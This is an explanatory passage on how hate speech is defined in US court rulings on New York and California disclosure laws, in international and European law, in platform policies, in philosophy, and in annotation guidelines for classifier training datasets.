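1. Can a network's published policy comply if it doesn't refer to or address the content in the state's definition?
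2. Can a reporting tool comply if it doesn't mention that content?
3. Must a network reply to each person who reports hateful conduct?

The law would probably survive if the answers were yes, yes and no.

Judge Jacobs dissented because he saw no reading that could save the law, which he called "about as constitutional as dukedoms". He argued that because its title includes the words "hateful conduct prohibited", ordinary readers would assume that it bans protected speech, whatever judges later said about it. He also worried that the attorney general could fine networks for moderating inconsistently with their own policies. In reply to that second concern, the majority read the law as imposing no liability for how a network handles a particular complaint. Under that reading, a network could at most be liable for knowingly misstating its policy.

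Even a legal news report, Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026), wrongly described the law as "requiring social media companies to deter hate speech", which supports Jacobs's point about ordinary readers.

### The state court's narrow reading

In *Volokh v. James* (2025), a one-sentence order, all seven judges of the New York Court of Appeals agreed to take the questions. On 23 June 2026, the court answered them yes, yes and no, by four votes to three.

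Under Judge Cannataro's majority opinion, which NYSBA quotes at length, networks have to do very little. A plain "report" button is enough if people can use it to report anything. The tool must make a reply possible, but the network does not have to send one. The published policy must be broad enough to cover content that meets the state's definition, but it does not have to mention the definition. The policy is sufficient if an ordinary user can "readily infer" how the network will handle a report of such content. A network could even announce that, out of respect for free expression, it will never remove anything.

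Judge Garcia, joined by two colleagues, dissented in part. *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct* (Mann and Polster, 2026) reports that, in the dissenters' view, the majority's interpretation effectively removed the definition of hateful conduct from the Hateful Conduct Law. Mann and Polster, lawyers in private practice, doubt that many legislators intended such a weak law. But they add that the dissenters' reading would probably have led the Second Circuit to block the law altogether.

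The dissenters' charge is largely fair, because a network can now comply without ever deciding what counts as vilifying a group. The definition still has a small effect, since it sets a minimum scope for the policy. A policy that dealt only with copyright complaints, for example, would presumably fall short, because users couldn't tell from it what would happen to a report about P2.

This limited role still leaves the plaintiffs an argument. The Second Circuit had objected to any duty to publish a policy that would "affirmatively encompass" speech within the state's definition, and the state court says the policy must be broad enough to "encompass, or include" such speech. The two positions can probably be reconciled, because a catch-all line such as "we review all reports at our discretion" covers P2 without naming hateful conduct, and the Second Circuit had mentioned a catch-all as a possible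 way to comply.

By mid-July 2026, the Second Circuit had ordered further briefs from both sides. Mann and Polster expected the court to reverse Carter and let the law take effect. As of early December 2026, the court appears to have issued no new ruling, in which case the injunction still stands.

### Is a platform's definition a fact or an opinion?

Other laws go further and require companies to report how they define and handle hate speech. Federal judges in California and New York have reached opposite conclusions about whether a state can require this.

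California required social media companies to tell its attorney general whether their terms of service defined certain kinds of content, including "hate speech or racism", extremism and disinformation. They also had to describe in detail how they moderated each kind, and to report how much of it users had flagged and how much the companies had acted on. X, formerly Twitter, sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* and ruled for X.

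The Ninth Circuit accepted that a company's moderation policies might be commercial speech, but said that the company's opinions about those policies and reasons for them were "different in character and kind". The law made each company "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State". A company that filled in the report would reveal, for example, whether it thought a post quoting slogans from campus protests was hate speech. The judges also thought the law demanded more than consumers needed, since a company could usefully tell the public whether it moderated certain categories of speech without defining them.

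New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act resembles the California law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024, and it took effect in October 2025. It applies to companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue, according to The Jerusalem Post. They must publish clear terms of service, explain how users can report violations, and give the attorney general information about reported posts and how the companies handled them. They must also disclose whether and how their terms address hate speech. X sued again in June 2025, calling the act a government attempt to "eliminate" speech it disliked, Fortune (2025) reported.

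This time X lost, when Judge John Cronan of the federal trial court in Manhattan dismissed *X Corp. v. James* on 26 August 2026. He held that the act required "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about moderation policies, and that this requirement was reasonably related to New York's interest in letting people make informed choices about social media. *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech law* (Stempel, 2026) also quotes him as saying that businesses "always exercise their discretion, judgment, and opinions" when they make decisions. He presumably meant that a statement of what a policy says is factual even if the policy itself is full of opinions.

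A hypothetical platform might report: "Our rules define hate speech as an attack on people over a protected characteristic. In March we removed 4,000 posts under that rule." Under Cronan's approach, both sentences are statements of fact about the company, because each is true or false and the company can check its records. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the report is contested opinion, because each removal depends on a judgement that a post was hateful, and the state has made the company announce those judgements under the heading "hate speech".

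Cronan's view is more convincing for the first sentence, because a company that already has a written definition reveals little by repeating it, and users have an obvious interest in knowing the rules. The Ninth Circuit's view is more convincing for the second, because counting hateful posts requires first deciding which posts are hateful, whereas measuring the calories in a burger requires no such opinion. The state also chose the category, so a company whose rules never use the term "hate speech" must either say so or sort its decisions under the state's label. Even saying that it has no such rule could sound like an admission.

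Cronan is a trial judge, so his ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the disagreement is not yet a formal split between federal appeals courts. An appeal by X would go to the Second Circuit, whose 2025 opinion in *Volokh* contains support for both sides. The court called a neutral duty to disclose moderation policies factual and uncontroversial, but it also cited *Bonta* with approval in explaining why New York couldn't make networks describe their moderation in terms of the state's definition. The Stop Hiding Hate Act falls between these two requirements, because it names hate speech as a topic but leaves companies to say whether and how their own terms address it.

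### What a state may ask and what it may not impose

The rulings suggest that a state's chances fall as its demands get closer to the platform's own judgement about what is hateful.

| What the state demands | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Provide a general tool for reporting posts | Allowed. The Second Circuit treats this as a rule about conduct, not speech. |
| Publish whatever moderation policy the platform has | Probably allowed under *Zauderer*, on the Second Circuit's reasoning in *Volokh*. |
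| Report whether and how the platform's rules define hate speech, and what it did about such posts | Disputed. *Bonta* went against the state and *X Corp. v. James* went in its favour. |
| Write the policy or the reporting tool around the state's definition | Not allowed, according to the Second Circuit in *Volokh*. |
| Remove every post that meets a broad state definition | Almost certainly not allowed, because the definition includes protected speech and *Moody* protects the platform's choices. |

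A state has more freedom to regulate speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. The Second Circuit said that New York may regulate incitement, true threats and fighting words. But a law limited to those categories would not apply to P1 or P2, and legislators wanted a broader definition to cover posts like these.

The dispute over reporting also affects how well outsiders can check a platform's classifier for mistakes, because they need to know the definition it is supposed to apply. If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit, outsiders will generally have to rely on what companies choose to publish. Cronan's approach would give them more information, but removal counts would not show which company had more hate speech, because each company would be using its own definition.

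## Why no definition is universal

Governments disagree about hate speech at least as much as companies do. The Future of Free Speech's *Global Handbook on Hate Speech Laws*, a guide to the laws of nearly every country, says that the term has no universally accepted definition. It uses a very wide one, from offensive remarks to direct incitement to violence, to include as many countries as possible. The same organisation uses a different definition in *Hate Speech and the First Amendment*, a handout for American readers. The handout ties hate speech to "inherent characteristics" and gives religion as an example, although people can change their religion.

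### What the treaties require

Two UN treaties oblige states to ban some hateful speech. Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) requires them to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". Article 4 of the convention against racial discrimination (CERD) requires them to criminalize "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred".

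The two duties overlap but are not identical. Distributing a pamphlet that argues, in the style of a science textbook, that one race is less intelligent than another falls under Article 4, but it falls under Article 20(2) only if it also amounts to incitement. Article 20(2) also covers incitement to religious hatred, whereas Article 4 is about race, colour and ethnic origin. Article 4 requires states to act with "due regard" for other human rights, which gives a government that values free speech some room to do less.

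The United States ratified both treaties but opted out of the parts that conflict with the First Amendment. Its 1992 reservation to the ICCPR, in *United States of America CCPR Reservations and Declarations*, provides that Article 20 does not "authorize or require legislation or other action" restricting speech that the Constitution protects. In its reservation to the other treaty, printed in the United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1994), the US rejects any obligation to restrict such speech, "in particular under Articles 4 and 7". The treaties therefore bind the US only where its own law already allows punishment, so it has no duty to act against P1 ("Group A people live off our money") or P2 ("Group A are vermin").

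Other governments seem to have accepted the US reservation on Article 20. Eleven European states objected to parts of the US ratification of the ICCPR, chiefly because the US kept the right to execute people for crimes committed before they turned 18, but none singled out the Article 20 reservation. Australia also had doubts about the article. In a reservation reproduced in Coleman's *International 'Hate Speech' Provisions*, it kept the right not to pass any further laws on the subject.

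### How Europe and Canada put it into criminal law

The EU has tried to make its members' laws more alike. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires every member state to punish "publicly inciting to violence or hatred" against a group, or a member of one, defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The list omits sex, sexual orientation and disability, and member states differ over which of these to add.

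The ministers who adopted the decision conceded in its preamble that "full harmonisation of criminal laws is currently not possible", because national traditions differ too much. They let each state punish only conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. A calm, footnoted article urging readers to hate Group A could therefore be a crime in one member state and lawful in another, even if both complied with the decision. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a 2014 European Commission report found that most member states had laws against public incitement to racist violence and hatred, but that several had not fully implemented the decision.

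Germany, often presented as the opposite of the US, has no crime called hate speech either, as the German teaching text *Hate speech im Internet* points out. The nearest offence is Volksverhetzung, usually translated as incitement to hatred, in section 130 of the criminal code. The section originally dealt with stirring up class struggle, and legislators rewrote it in 1960 after a series of antisemitic and Nazi incidents.

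The first subsection of the German Criminal Code's *Section 130 Incitement to hatred* (2018) prohibits inciting hatred against a group or calling for violent or arbitrary measures against it. It also prohibits attacking people's human dignity by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming the group. In both cases the speech must be of a kind that could disturb the public peace. P2 doesn't urge anyone to act, but it calls people vermin, which comes close to denying that they are human. A German prosecutor could therefore plausibly rely on the dignity offence, which has no equivalent in US law.

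The section also covers an unusual range of groups: national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, and "parts of the population", a phrase that an appeals court in Cologne applied to women in 2020. But a paper published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, notes that the victims must be part of the population inside Germany. If all the members of Group A live abroad, the section does not cover P2, whatever its author's motives. Legislators also had to amend the text to satisfy the EU. *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code*, by the German anti-discrimination organisation BUG, explains that the older wording mentioned only segments of the population, whereas the EU also required protection for individual members of a group.

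*Strafrechtsverschärfung* (Rath, 2026) describes a plan to bar anyone sentenced to at least a year for Volksverhetzung from standing for election or becoming a civil servant.

Canada's main hate speech offence, in section 319(2) of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), is wilfully promoting hatred against an identifiable group, except in private conversation. The grounds for identifying a group, which LawNow lists, include race, religion, age, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and disability. Prosecutors don't have to show any risk of disorder, but they must show that the speaker was promoting hatred, which the code defines as an extreme emotion that goes with "vilification and detestation". A statement does not qualify "solely because it discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends".

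New York's Hateful Conduct Law covers posts that "vilify, humiliate, or incite violence against" a group. A post that merely humiliates a group therefore meets New York's definition of hateful conduct but not Canada's definition of hatred. The definitions differ because a Canadian who meets Canada's can go to prison for two years, while a New Yorker who meets the state's faces no legal penalty.

The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-9* (2026) added a definition of hatred to the Criminal Code, in the same words the country's Supreme Court had used since *R. v. Keegstra* in 1990. The bill also repealed, from 18 July 2026, a defence for people expressing an opinion on a religious subject or text. Legislators kept the repeal despite objections from lawyers, civil liberties organisations and faith groups, according to CCCC's *Bill C-9* (2026), an account by an association of Christian charities.

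Parliament tried to reassure people such as preachers with a clause stating that the offence doesn't prohibit religious, political or scientific statements on matters of public interest unless the speaker wilfully promotes hatred. This is circular, because the clause protects only speakers who haven't committed the offence.

### Definitions with no penalty attached

A definition can be broad when it isn't used to decide whom to punish. The UN's 2019 *Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech* acknowledges that international law doesn't define hate speech. For its own purposes, it counts any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, race, gender, a few other listed traits or any "other identity factor". This working definition is meant for UN staff who monitor and respond to hate speech,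 and the UN does not want governments to prosecute most of the speech it covers.

Platforms need a definition that their moderators can apply, and they can change it at any time. Facebook's older policy, as quoted by The Future of Free Speech, defined hate speech as a "direct attack" on people over protected characteristics. It defined an attack as dehumanising speech, harmful stereotypes, statements of inferiority, or calls for exclusion or segregation. On 7 January 2025, Facebook's parent company Meta renamed the policy "Hateful Conduct" and added exceptions. The exceptions let users allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and argue for excluding people from military, police and teaching jobs because of their gender. Meta also dropped a rule against comparing women to household objects.

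A post calling gay people mentally ill broke Meta's rules on 6 January and complied with them a day later. The basic definition had barely changed, since Meta still banned direct attacks on people over much the same characteristics. The important changes were all in the detailed rules. A researcher who compared only the opening sentences of the two policies would have concluded that little had changed, and a classifier trained on moderators' decisions from 2024 would have kept applying the old rules. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily.

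YouTube's hate speech policy covers content that promotes violence or hatred, and its list of protected groups has included military veterans and the victims of major violent events. "Veterans are vermin" would be hate speech under that list, but Meta's list of protected characteristics doesn't cover veterans.

### Content, intent and harm

Alice Marwick and Ross Miller, in *Online Harassment, Defamation, and Hateful Speech* (2014), distinguish three elements that people use to define hate speech. A content-based definition depends on what the words express, an intent-based one on what the speaker was trying to do, and a harm-based one on what the words cause or are likely to cause.

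Suppose a historian posts P2, quoting a 1930s newspaper without saying so. The words express contempt for Group A, so the post meets a crude content-based definition. It doesn't meet an intent-based one, because the historian wants to document contempt, not spread it. Whether it meets a harm-based definition depends on how readers respond. If they take it as the historian's own view and start abusing members of Group A, the post has done harm even though the historian didn't intend it.

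Content is the easiest of the three for annotators to judge because they can see it. Judging by content also produces the most obvious mistakes. For example, annotators might label P5 as an attack on Group A, although its speaker is a member of Group A who reports being called vermin. Few of the legal texts rely on content alone.

| Text | Groups | What the speech must do | Intent required? | Public effect required? |
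|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR Article 20(2) | National, racial, religious | Advocate hatred in a way that incites | Implied by "advocacy" | Incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence |
| CERD Article 4(a) | Racial, ethnic | Spread ideas of racial superiority or hatred | Not stated | No |
| EU Framework Decision | Racial, religious, national, ethnic | Publicly incite violence or hatred | Yes | Only if the member state chooses |
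| German section 130(1) | The same, plus other parts of the domestic population | Incite hatred, call for violent or arbitrary measures, or attack human dignity | Yes | Must be capable of disturbing the peace |
| Canadian section 319(2) | A long fixed list | Promote hatred outside private conversation | Yes, "wilfully" | No |
| UN strategy, 2019 | Any identity factor | Attack or use pejorative or discriminatory language | No | No |
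| Meta policy, January 2025 | A long fixed list | Directly attack people | No | No |

These definitions can't be ranked from strict to lenient because they differ over the groups protected, the type of attack, the speaker's aim and the likely result, and knowing that two definitions agree on one of these tells you little about the others. Canada protects more groups than the EU requires, but its code explicitly excludes speech that only humiliates. CERD is the strictest text on race but does not cover attacks on gay people.

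### Five questions, two sets of answers

Khurana and colleagues propose five criteria to keep these questions separate. They suggest answering each question for the task at hand and then turning the answers into instructions for annotators.

The first criterion is which target groups count. The second is whether they include socially dominant groups. As a middle option, a definition might ignore insults to a dominant group but still count calls for violence against it. The third is who is speaking. A member of the targeted group who reuses a slur to make it less hurtful may deserve an exemption, while a chief executive who disparages female engineers can do more damage than an ordinary user with the same opinion. None of the 20 English-language datasets in the researchers' comparison mentions the speaker, probably because annotators rarely know who wrote a post.

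The fourth criterion, which the researchers insist on, is the type of reference to the group. The text must contain a stereotype, a characteristic of the group or a slur, because otherwise nothing connects the abuse to the group. "They should lock you up!" is nasty, but it becomes hate speech only if the writer adds, say, a slur for the victim's ethnicity. The last criterion is the potential consequence. The researchers treat inciting violence or hatred as standard, and discrimination and plain insult as optional. Nobody has to prove that the words had the effect, only that they could.

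As an exercise, the researchers applied the criteria to Dutch criminal law. Inciting hatred, violence or discrimination counts for every group on the Dutch list, but a group insult does not count when the group is defined by gender. "Catholics are vermin" therefore counts as a group insult, while "women are vermin" counts only if an annotator thinks it incites hatred. The researchers call this exclusion debatable but keep it because the task was to follow the law.

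The following table fills in the criteria for two definitions. The broad definition is modelled on the UN strategy and exempts people who report or reclaim abuse. The US-style definition covers only incitement and true threats, and it adds a group element because the First Amendment exceptions have none.

| Criterion | Broad definition | US-style definition |
|---|---|---|
| Target groups | Any identity factor | Any identity factor |
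| Dominant groups | Included | Included |
| Speaker | Exempt if reporting or reclaiming abuse | Identity is irrelevant, but state of mind must be proved |
| Reference to the group | Stereotype, characteristic or slur | Stereotype, characteristic or slur |
| Potential consequence | Insult is enough | Likely, imminent lawless action, or fear of violence |
| **P1:** "Group A people live off our money." | Hateful | Not hateful |
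| **P2:** "Group A are vermin." | Hateful | Not hateful |
| **P5:** a member of Group A writes, "A man on the bus called us vermin today." | Not hateful | Not hateful |

The labels for P1 and P2 change between definitions because of the last criterion alone. If a developer changed only the consequence in the US-style definition, from violence to insult, both posts would count as hateful. A compromise is to count speech that incites hatred, as the ICCPR, Germany and Canada do in different ways. P2 then becomes a borderline case that many annotators would call hateful. P1 probably would not count, although Khurana and colleagues warn that calling a non-dominant group leeches, which is close to P1 in meaning, can itself incite hatred.

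Both definitions exclude P5, but for unrelated reasons. The US-style definition excludes it because the post contains no threat and urges no crime, whoever wrote it. The broad definition excludes it only because of the speaker exemption. None of the 20 datasets includes that exemption, so an annotator would see a post that mentions a group and uses a dehumanising word, and would have no instruction on how to treat quotations.

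The second criterion can also decide a case by itself. If Group A is the dominant group in its country and the definition protects only non-dominant groups, then P1 and P2 are both labeled harmless. A developer whose classifier runs in several countries would need to decide which groups are dominant in each, because a majority in one country is often a minority in a neighboring one.

The criteria fit US law imperfectly. Intent is central to incitement, and recklessness to threats, but the scheme has no separate criterion for the speaker's state of mind. State of mind has to go under "speaker", along with the speaker's identity and status. The scheme also has no way to specify how severe an attack must be. Khurana and colleagues point out that "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both incite violence, but only the second endangers lives.

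### Is there a common core?

The philosopher Alexander Brown argues against treating the differing definitions as rival descriptions of one thing in a two-part article, *What Is Hate Speech?* (2017). He first disputes the assumption that hate speech must express or come from hatred. If a politician who felt nothing about Group A posted P2 to win votes, most people would call the post hate speech, even after learning the politician's motive.

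Brown concludes that hate speech is a family resemblance concept, a term from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein's example was the word "game". Chess, football and patience have overlapping similarities, but it is hard to find a feature that all games share and nothing else does. Similarly, one instance of hate speech may contain a slur but call for no action, while another is politely worded and calls for deportations.

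Andrew Sellars, a legal scholar, reached a similar position from the opposite direction. In *Defining Hate Speech* (2016), Sellars surveyed definitions from scholars, lawmakers and platforms, and drew out eight recurring traits instead of proposing a ninth definition to compete with them:

- the speech targets a group, or an individual as a member of one;
- it expresses hatred;
- it causes harm;
- the speaker intends harm;
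- it incites further bad actions;
- it is public or directed at a member of the group;
- a violent response is possible in the context;
- it has no redeeming purpose.

The more of these traits a statement has, the more confident we can be in calling it hate speech. P2 was posted publicly, clearly targets a group, expresses something like hatred and has no obvious redeeming purpose, so it has four of the eight traits. It doesn't incite anything, and we can't judge the other three (harm, intent and the chance of violence) from the text. This count is more informative than a yes or no, but a moderator choosing whether to delete the post still has to decide how many traits are enough.

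The definitions do overlap, however. Every text in the first table above requires some connection to a group. Even the German ban on glorifying Nazi rule, in a later subsection of section 130, applies only where the speaker violates the dignity of the regime's victims, according to the translation in the UN's UNODC database of laws. The clearest exception so far is the English and Danish codebook, which typically counts demeaning insults to any individual as hateful, arguably a loose use of the term. Khurana and colleagues also regard the link to a group as what separates hate speech from other abuse.

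The texts share a core, roughly "something negative about people because of their group", but it is too general to classify anything. It covers P2, P5, which repeats an insult to the group, and even an accurate news report about crime rates among young men. Any definition precise enough to separate these has to add a requirement about purpose, severity or effect, and the texts disagree about that requirement. Brown's account is right that no list of features is both shared by everyone and sufficient, which is the point that matters most to a developer. It is less helpful for deciding where the category ends. P1 resembles racist propaganda in some respects and an ordinary complaint about taxes in others, and noticing both resemblances doesn't settle how to label it.

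### Should the law ban it?

Some of the disagreement is about wording, but much of it is about what hate speech does to people and whether to trust a government to stop it. Supporters of hate speech laws explain its harm in different ways, and each explanation leads to a different definition.

Jeremy Waldron's *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) is mainly about dignity, by which Waldron means a person's standing as an equal member of society. People need to be confident that their neighbours will treat them as human beings when they go to work or take their children to school, and Waldron calls this confidence "assurance". Public hate speech undermines it by conveying to its targets that they aren't safe or welcome, and to other bigots that they have company. Waldron compares the effect to pollution, where each source adds little but the total is harmful. On this view, P2 is much worse on a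 billboard than in a private chat, and the harm doesn't depend on hurt feelings. Waldron would protect believers from attacks on their own standing, but not from mockery of their religion.

That last distinction is difficult to apply. Khurana and colleagues note that Dutch law makes a similar one, protecting members of a religion while broadly permitting criticism of the religion itself. Their test case is the hashtag #BanIslam, which names a religion, but a Muslim who sees it trending could reasonably conclude that many people want Muslims gone.

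The legal scholar Richard Delgado starts from the injury to an individual. *Words That Wound* (1982) proposes that victims should be able to sue over racial insults. They would have to prove that the defendant addressed the words to them and intended to demean them by reference to race, that they understood the words that way, and that a reasonable person would recognise a racial insult. If Group A is a racial group, P2 could qualify when shouted at somebody in the street, but not when posted for the world to read, which is the case that worries Waldron.

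Mari Matsuda's *Public Response to Racist Speech* (1989) describes the effects of racist messages on the people who receive them, including nightmares, high blood pressure and decisions to leave a job or a home. Matsuda would punish only messages of racial inferiority that are persecutory, hateful and degrading and that target a historically oppressed group. The second of Khurana and colleagues' criteria rests on the same reasoning, that an insult does more damage when the group it targets has faced centuries of violence and exclusion. One objection is that someone has to decide which groups count as oppressed, and in many conflicts each side has had people killed. Matsuda could reply that ignoring history is also a choice, and that it favours the group that already had more power.

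Ronald Dworkin objects to hate speech bans on grounds of legitimacy. In a foreword to the collection *Extreme Speech and Democracy* (2009), he argues that a majority may force its laws on people who disagree only if those people had a fair chance to influence the decision, by speaking as well as by voting. Suppose a country bans racial discrimination in hiring and also bans P1 and P2. A bigot who has to obey the first law can complain that the second stopped him from arguing against it.

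Waldron answers that legitimacy comes in degrees. Britain has had both kinds of law since the 1960s, and hardly anyone thinks that its ban on discrimination is therefore invalid. He adds that the bigot can make his political point in other words. "Group A receives too much public money" is an argument about the budget that no sensible hate speech law would restrict. Dworkin had already rejected this second answer in a 2006 essay, *The Right to Ridicule*, because a speaker who is forced to tone down a message ends up expressing a different one. That seems right about satire but is less convincing about P2, because little political argument remains once the reference to vermin is removed.

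C. Edwin Baker, in the chapter *Autonomy and Hate Speech* in the same collection, objects that a state has to respect people's autonomy, including their freedom to express even vile values. In Baker's view, speech usually does its damage through listeners, who decide what to believe and what to do about it, so the state should punish listeners who attack people and not the speaker. Delgado and Matsuda have a strong reply, because a slur can hurt the person who hears it without persuading them of anything. But this reply works best for face-to-face insults and does less to justify banning a pamphlet that its targets may never read.

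Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues in *HATE* (2018) that hate speech laws are unavoidably vague, so officials end up enforcing their own preferences, often against dissidents and the minorities the laws were meant to protect. In 1967, for example, a British court jailed the Black activist Michael X for a year under a two-year-old law against stirring up racial hatred.

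The Canadian code is about the best available response to the problem of vagueness. It defines hatred, excludes mere humiliation and offence, and requires the attorney general's consent before a prosecution for wilful promotion of hatred. A jury must still decide when dislike becomes "detestation". US juries make a similar judgment when they decide whether a threat was "serious", and few people think this is a reason to make threats legal.

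The evidence of abuse is harder to assess, partly because campaigners group different kinds of law together. In its handout, The Future of Free Speech warns of German police visiting people who had criticised local politicians, and of a Frenchman whom President Macron's lawyers pursued over billboards showing Macron as Hitler. These stories are alarming, but politicians are not a protected group, and a country could repeal its hate speech laws while keeping its laws against insulting politicians. The handout's claim that France has banned several organisations partly over "nebulous categories of hate speech" is closer to Strossen's point. Settling the matter would require knowing how often hate speech laws punish the wrong people and how much hatred they prevent, and anecdotes can't establish either.

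Most of these objections concern governments. A platform that deletes P2 does not put anyone in prison, and the author can post it somewhere else, so Dworkin's argument about legitimacy mostly does not apply. Strossen's worry about vague rules still applies, because a moderator with a vague policy also has to fall back on personal opinion. Someone can consistently oppose a law like Germany's and want Facebook to have a stricter policy than it has now, as long as the policy is clear enough for two moderators to read it the same way.

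## What training datasets count as hate speech

People who build hate speech datasets choose between definitions, as governments and platforms do, but they often don't document their choice. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a study of language models for moderating harmful content, notes that very few computer science papers state which definition they use. Most of the 28 English datasets that Bäumler and colleagues surveyed come with an explanation of each label, but not of the broader concept the labels are meant to capture. Wang and colleagues found that the creators of only 41 of 135 datasets had written their own definition. Of the definitions they could find, 60% name a basis for the hate, such as race or religion, and only 36% mention intent, which is central to US incitement law.

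Old hate speech datasets matter because researchers keep using them. *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) examined six popular ones, the oldest from 2016, and *To Jev or Not?* (October 2026) used HateXplain, from 2021, to test new moderation models. Anyone who reuses a dataset's labels also accepts the decisions of whoever wrote the definition, chose the posts and hired the annotators.

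### Two early datasets

Warner and Hirschberg (2012), in *Detecting Hate Speech on the World Wide Web*, observe that the First Amendment protects most hate speech, while websites' terms of service typically ban it. Their own definition, "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics" such as religion or gender, is much closer to the websites' rules. Under this definition, praising the Ku Klux Klan or boasting about one's own race doesn't count by itself, because it doesn't disparage anyone else. Needlessly calling a banker a "Jew banker" often counts, because it invokes a stereotype. A slur counts as hateful unless the spelling, the context or the speaker's identity suggests otherwise.

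Three annotators labelled 1,000 paragraphs from websites that the American Jewish Congress had helped identify as offensive. They could mark a paragraph as antisemitic, anti-black, anti-Muslim or any of four other kinds of hate, but the researchers analysed only antisemitism. The published error rates imply that about 6% of the paragraphs were antisemitic by majority vote. When the annotators reviewed the results, they found clear cases they had missed. One of the researchers corrected the labels, and the share rose to about 9%. The definition and the paragraphs did not change, so the annotators had missed about a third of the antisemitic paragraphs through carelessness.

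*Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) replaced the short definition with a list of eleven tests. A tweet qualifies if it meets any of them, for example by using a racist or sexist slur, attacking a minority or negatively stereotyping one. P1 ("Group A people live off our money") qualifies if Group A is a minority, and so does a tweet that supports the hashtag #BanIslam, which is a borderline case under Dutch law. Another test covers criticism of a minority "without a well founded argument", so annotators have to judge the reasoning as well as the hostility. A US law with that test would not survive a First Amendment challenge, because it would punish people for arguing badly on only one side of a debate.

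The two researchers labelled 16,914 tweets themselves, 20% of them as sexist, 12% as racist and the rest as neither. A 25-year-old gender studies student then reviewed the labels. Agreement was unusually high (kappa = 0.84), but reviewing existing labels probably made agreement more likely. When she changed a label, it was nearly always to "neither". Many of the disputed tweets were about female contestants on an Australian cookery show. For example, the researchers considered a tweet calling somebody's lemon tarts horrible to be sexist, and she disagreed.

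### The dataset that rejected the legal line

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) decide most explicitly how to treat US law. They state that the First Amendment protects hate speech, then describe the bans in Britain, Canada and France and the rules of Facebook and Twitter. They draw on these to define hate speech as language that conveys hatred of a particular group or is meant to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. They add that extreme cases may threaten or incite violence, but that limiting the definition to these "would exclude a large proportion of hate speech".

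The extreme cases are roughly the ones that a US government might be able to punish. It is circular to argue that a definition limited to these cases misses hate speech, because the posts it excludes are hate speech only if one already accepts a broader definition. A broader definition is still sensible for moderation, because platforms ban insults as well as threats and would have little use for a tool that ignored P2 ("Group A are vermin").

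The drawback is that one label covers speech that US law treats very differently. P2 is protected speech and P4, the private death threat, is very probably punishable, but both are "hate speech" in this dataset. Real tweets in the paper show the same problem. One demands that Asian people in Los Angeles be deported and Chinatown bulldozed. It is racist advocacy that isn't directed at an imminent crime, so it is almost certainly protected. Another insults a Jewish user, tells them that their time is coming and ends with "Heil Hitler!". It could be a true threat, depending on what else the sender had said and whether the sender knew how it would come across.

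Training on these labels doesn't teach a classifier the legal difference between an insult and a threat. Raising its threshold doesn't help, because the score estimates how likely people are to call a tweet hate speech, and they may be equally likely to apply that label to an insult and a threat. Someone who knows the law would have to relabel the posts to recover the distinction.

The definition is narrower, with a separate label, "offensive", for swearing, quoted rap lyrics and slurs that people use in everyday conversation without meaning to demean a group. Workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform, labelled each tweet "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither", with at least three people judging each one. The researchers told them that no word by itself made a tweet hateful. All 24,802 tweets contained terms from Hatebase, a website where users submit hateful words, but a majority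 of annotators labelled only 5% of the tweets hate speech and 76% offensive. Annotators unanimously labelled 1.3% hate speech.

The crowdworkers also tended to call racist and homophobic slurs hateful and sexist ones merely offensive, although the definition has no separate standard for women. It doesn't list any protected characteristics, and a list that included gender might have prevented this. Davidson and colleagues also found plain mistakes, such as a "hate speech" label on a tweet whose writer asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" name of the Redskins, an American football team. Their classifier flagged 61% of the tweets labelled as hate speech, and 44% of the tweets it flagged had that label.

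### How the label for threats disappeared

In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) reused most of the wording of Davidson and colleagues' definition of hate speech. They added a list of attributes, including race, religion, disability and gender, and left out the sentence about threats and incitement. They also consulted Black's Law Dictionary, a standard American reference, for their definitions, but it had no obvious effect on the one for hate speech, which cites only computer science papers.

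"Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior" first tested seven labels on 300 tweets. Annotators kept confusing "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", so the researchers merged them into "abusive". They dropped "cyberbullying" because annotators rarely chose it and because bullying is usually repeated, which a single tweet can't show. The final labels were "abusive", "hateful", "normal" and "spam".

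These changes made the task easier and improved agreement, but "cyberbullying" was the only label whose definition mentioned threats. "I will kill you tonight", sent to a stranger with no reference to any group, would now presumably be labeled "abusive", as would a tweet full of swearing. The dataset's labels therefore don't distinguish threats from insults, although they do distinguish group hatred from other abuse.

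Five crowdworkers judged each of the 80,000 tweets, and they chose "hateful" in 7.5% of their judgments. Almost half of the workers were from Venezuela and about a tenth were from the United States. Many of the workers were probably judging American slang in a second language, though that doesn't make their labels wrong.

### Two datasets that used legal sources

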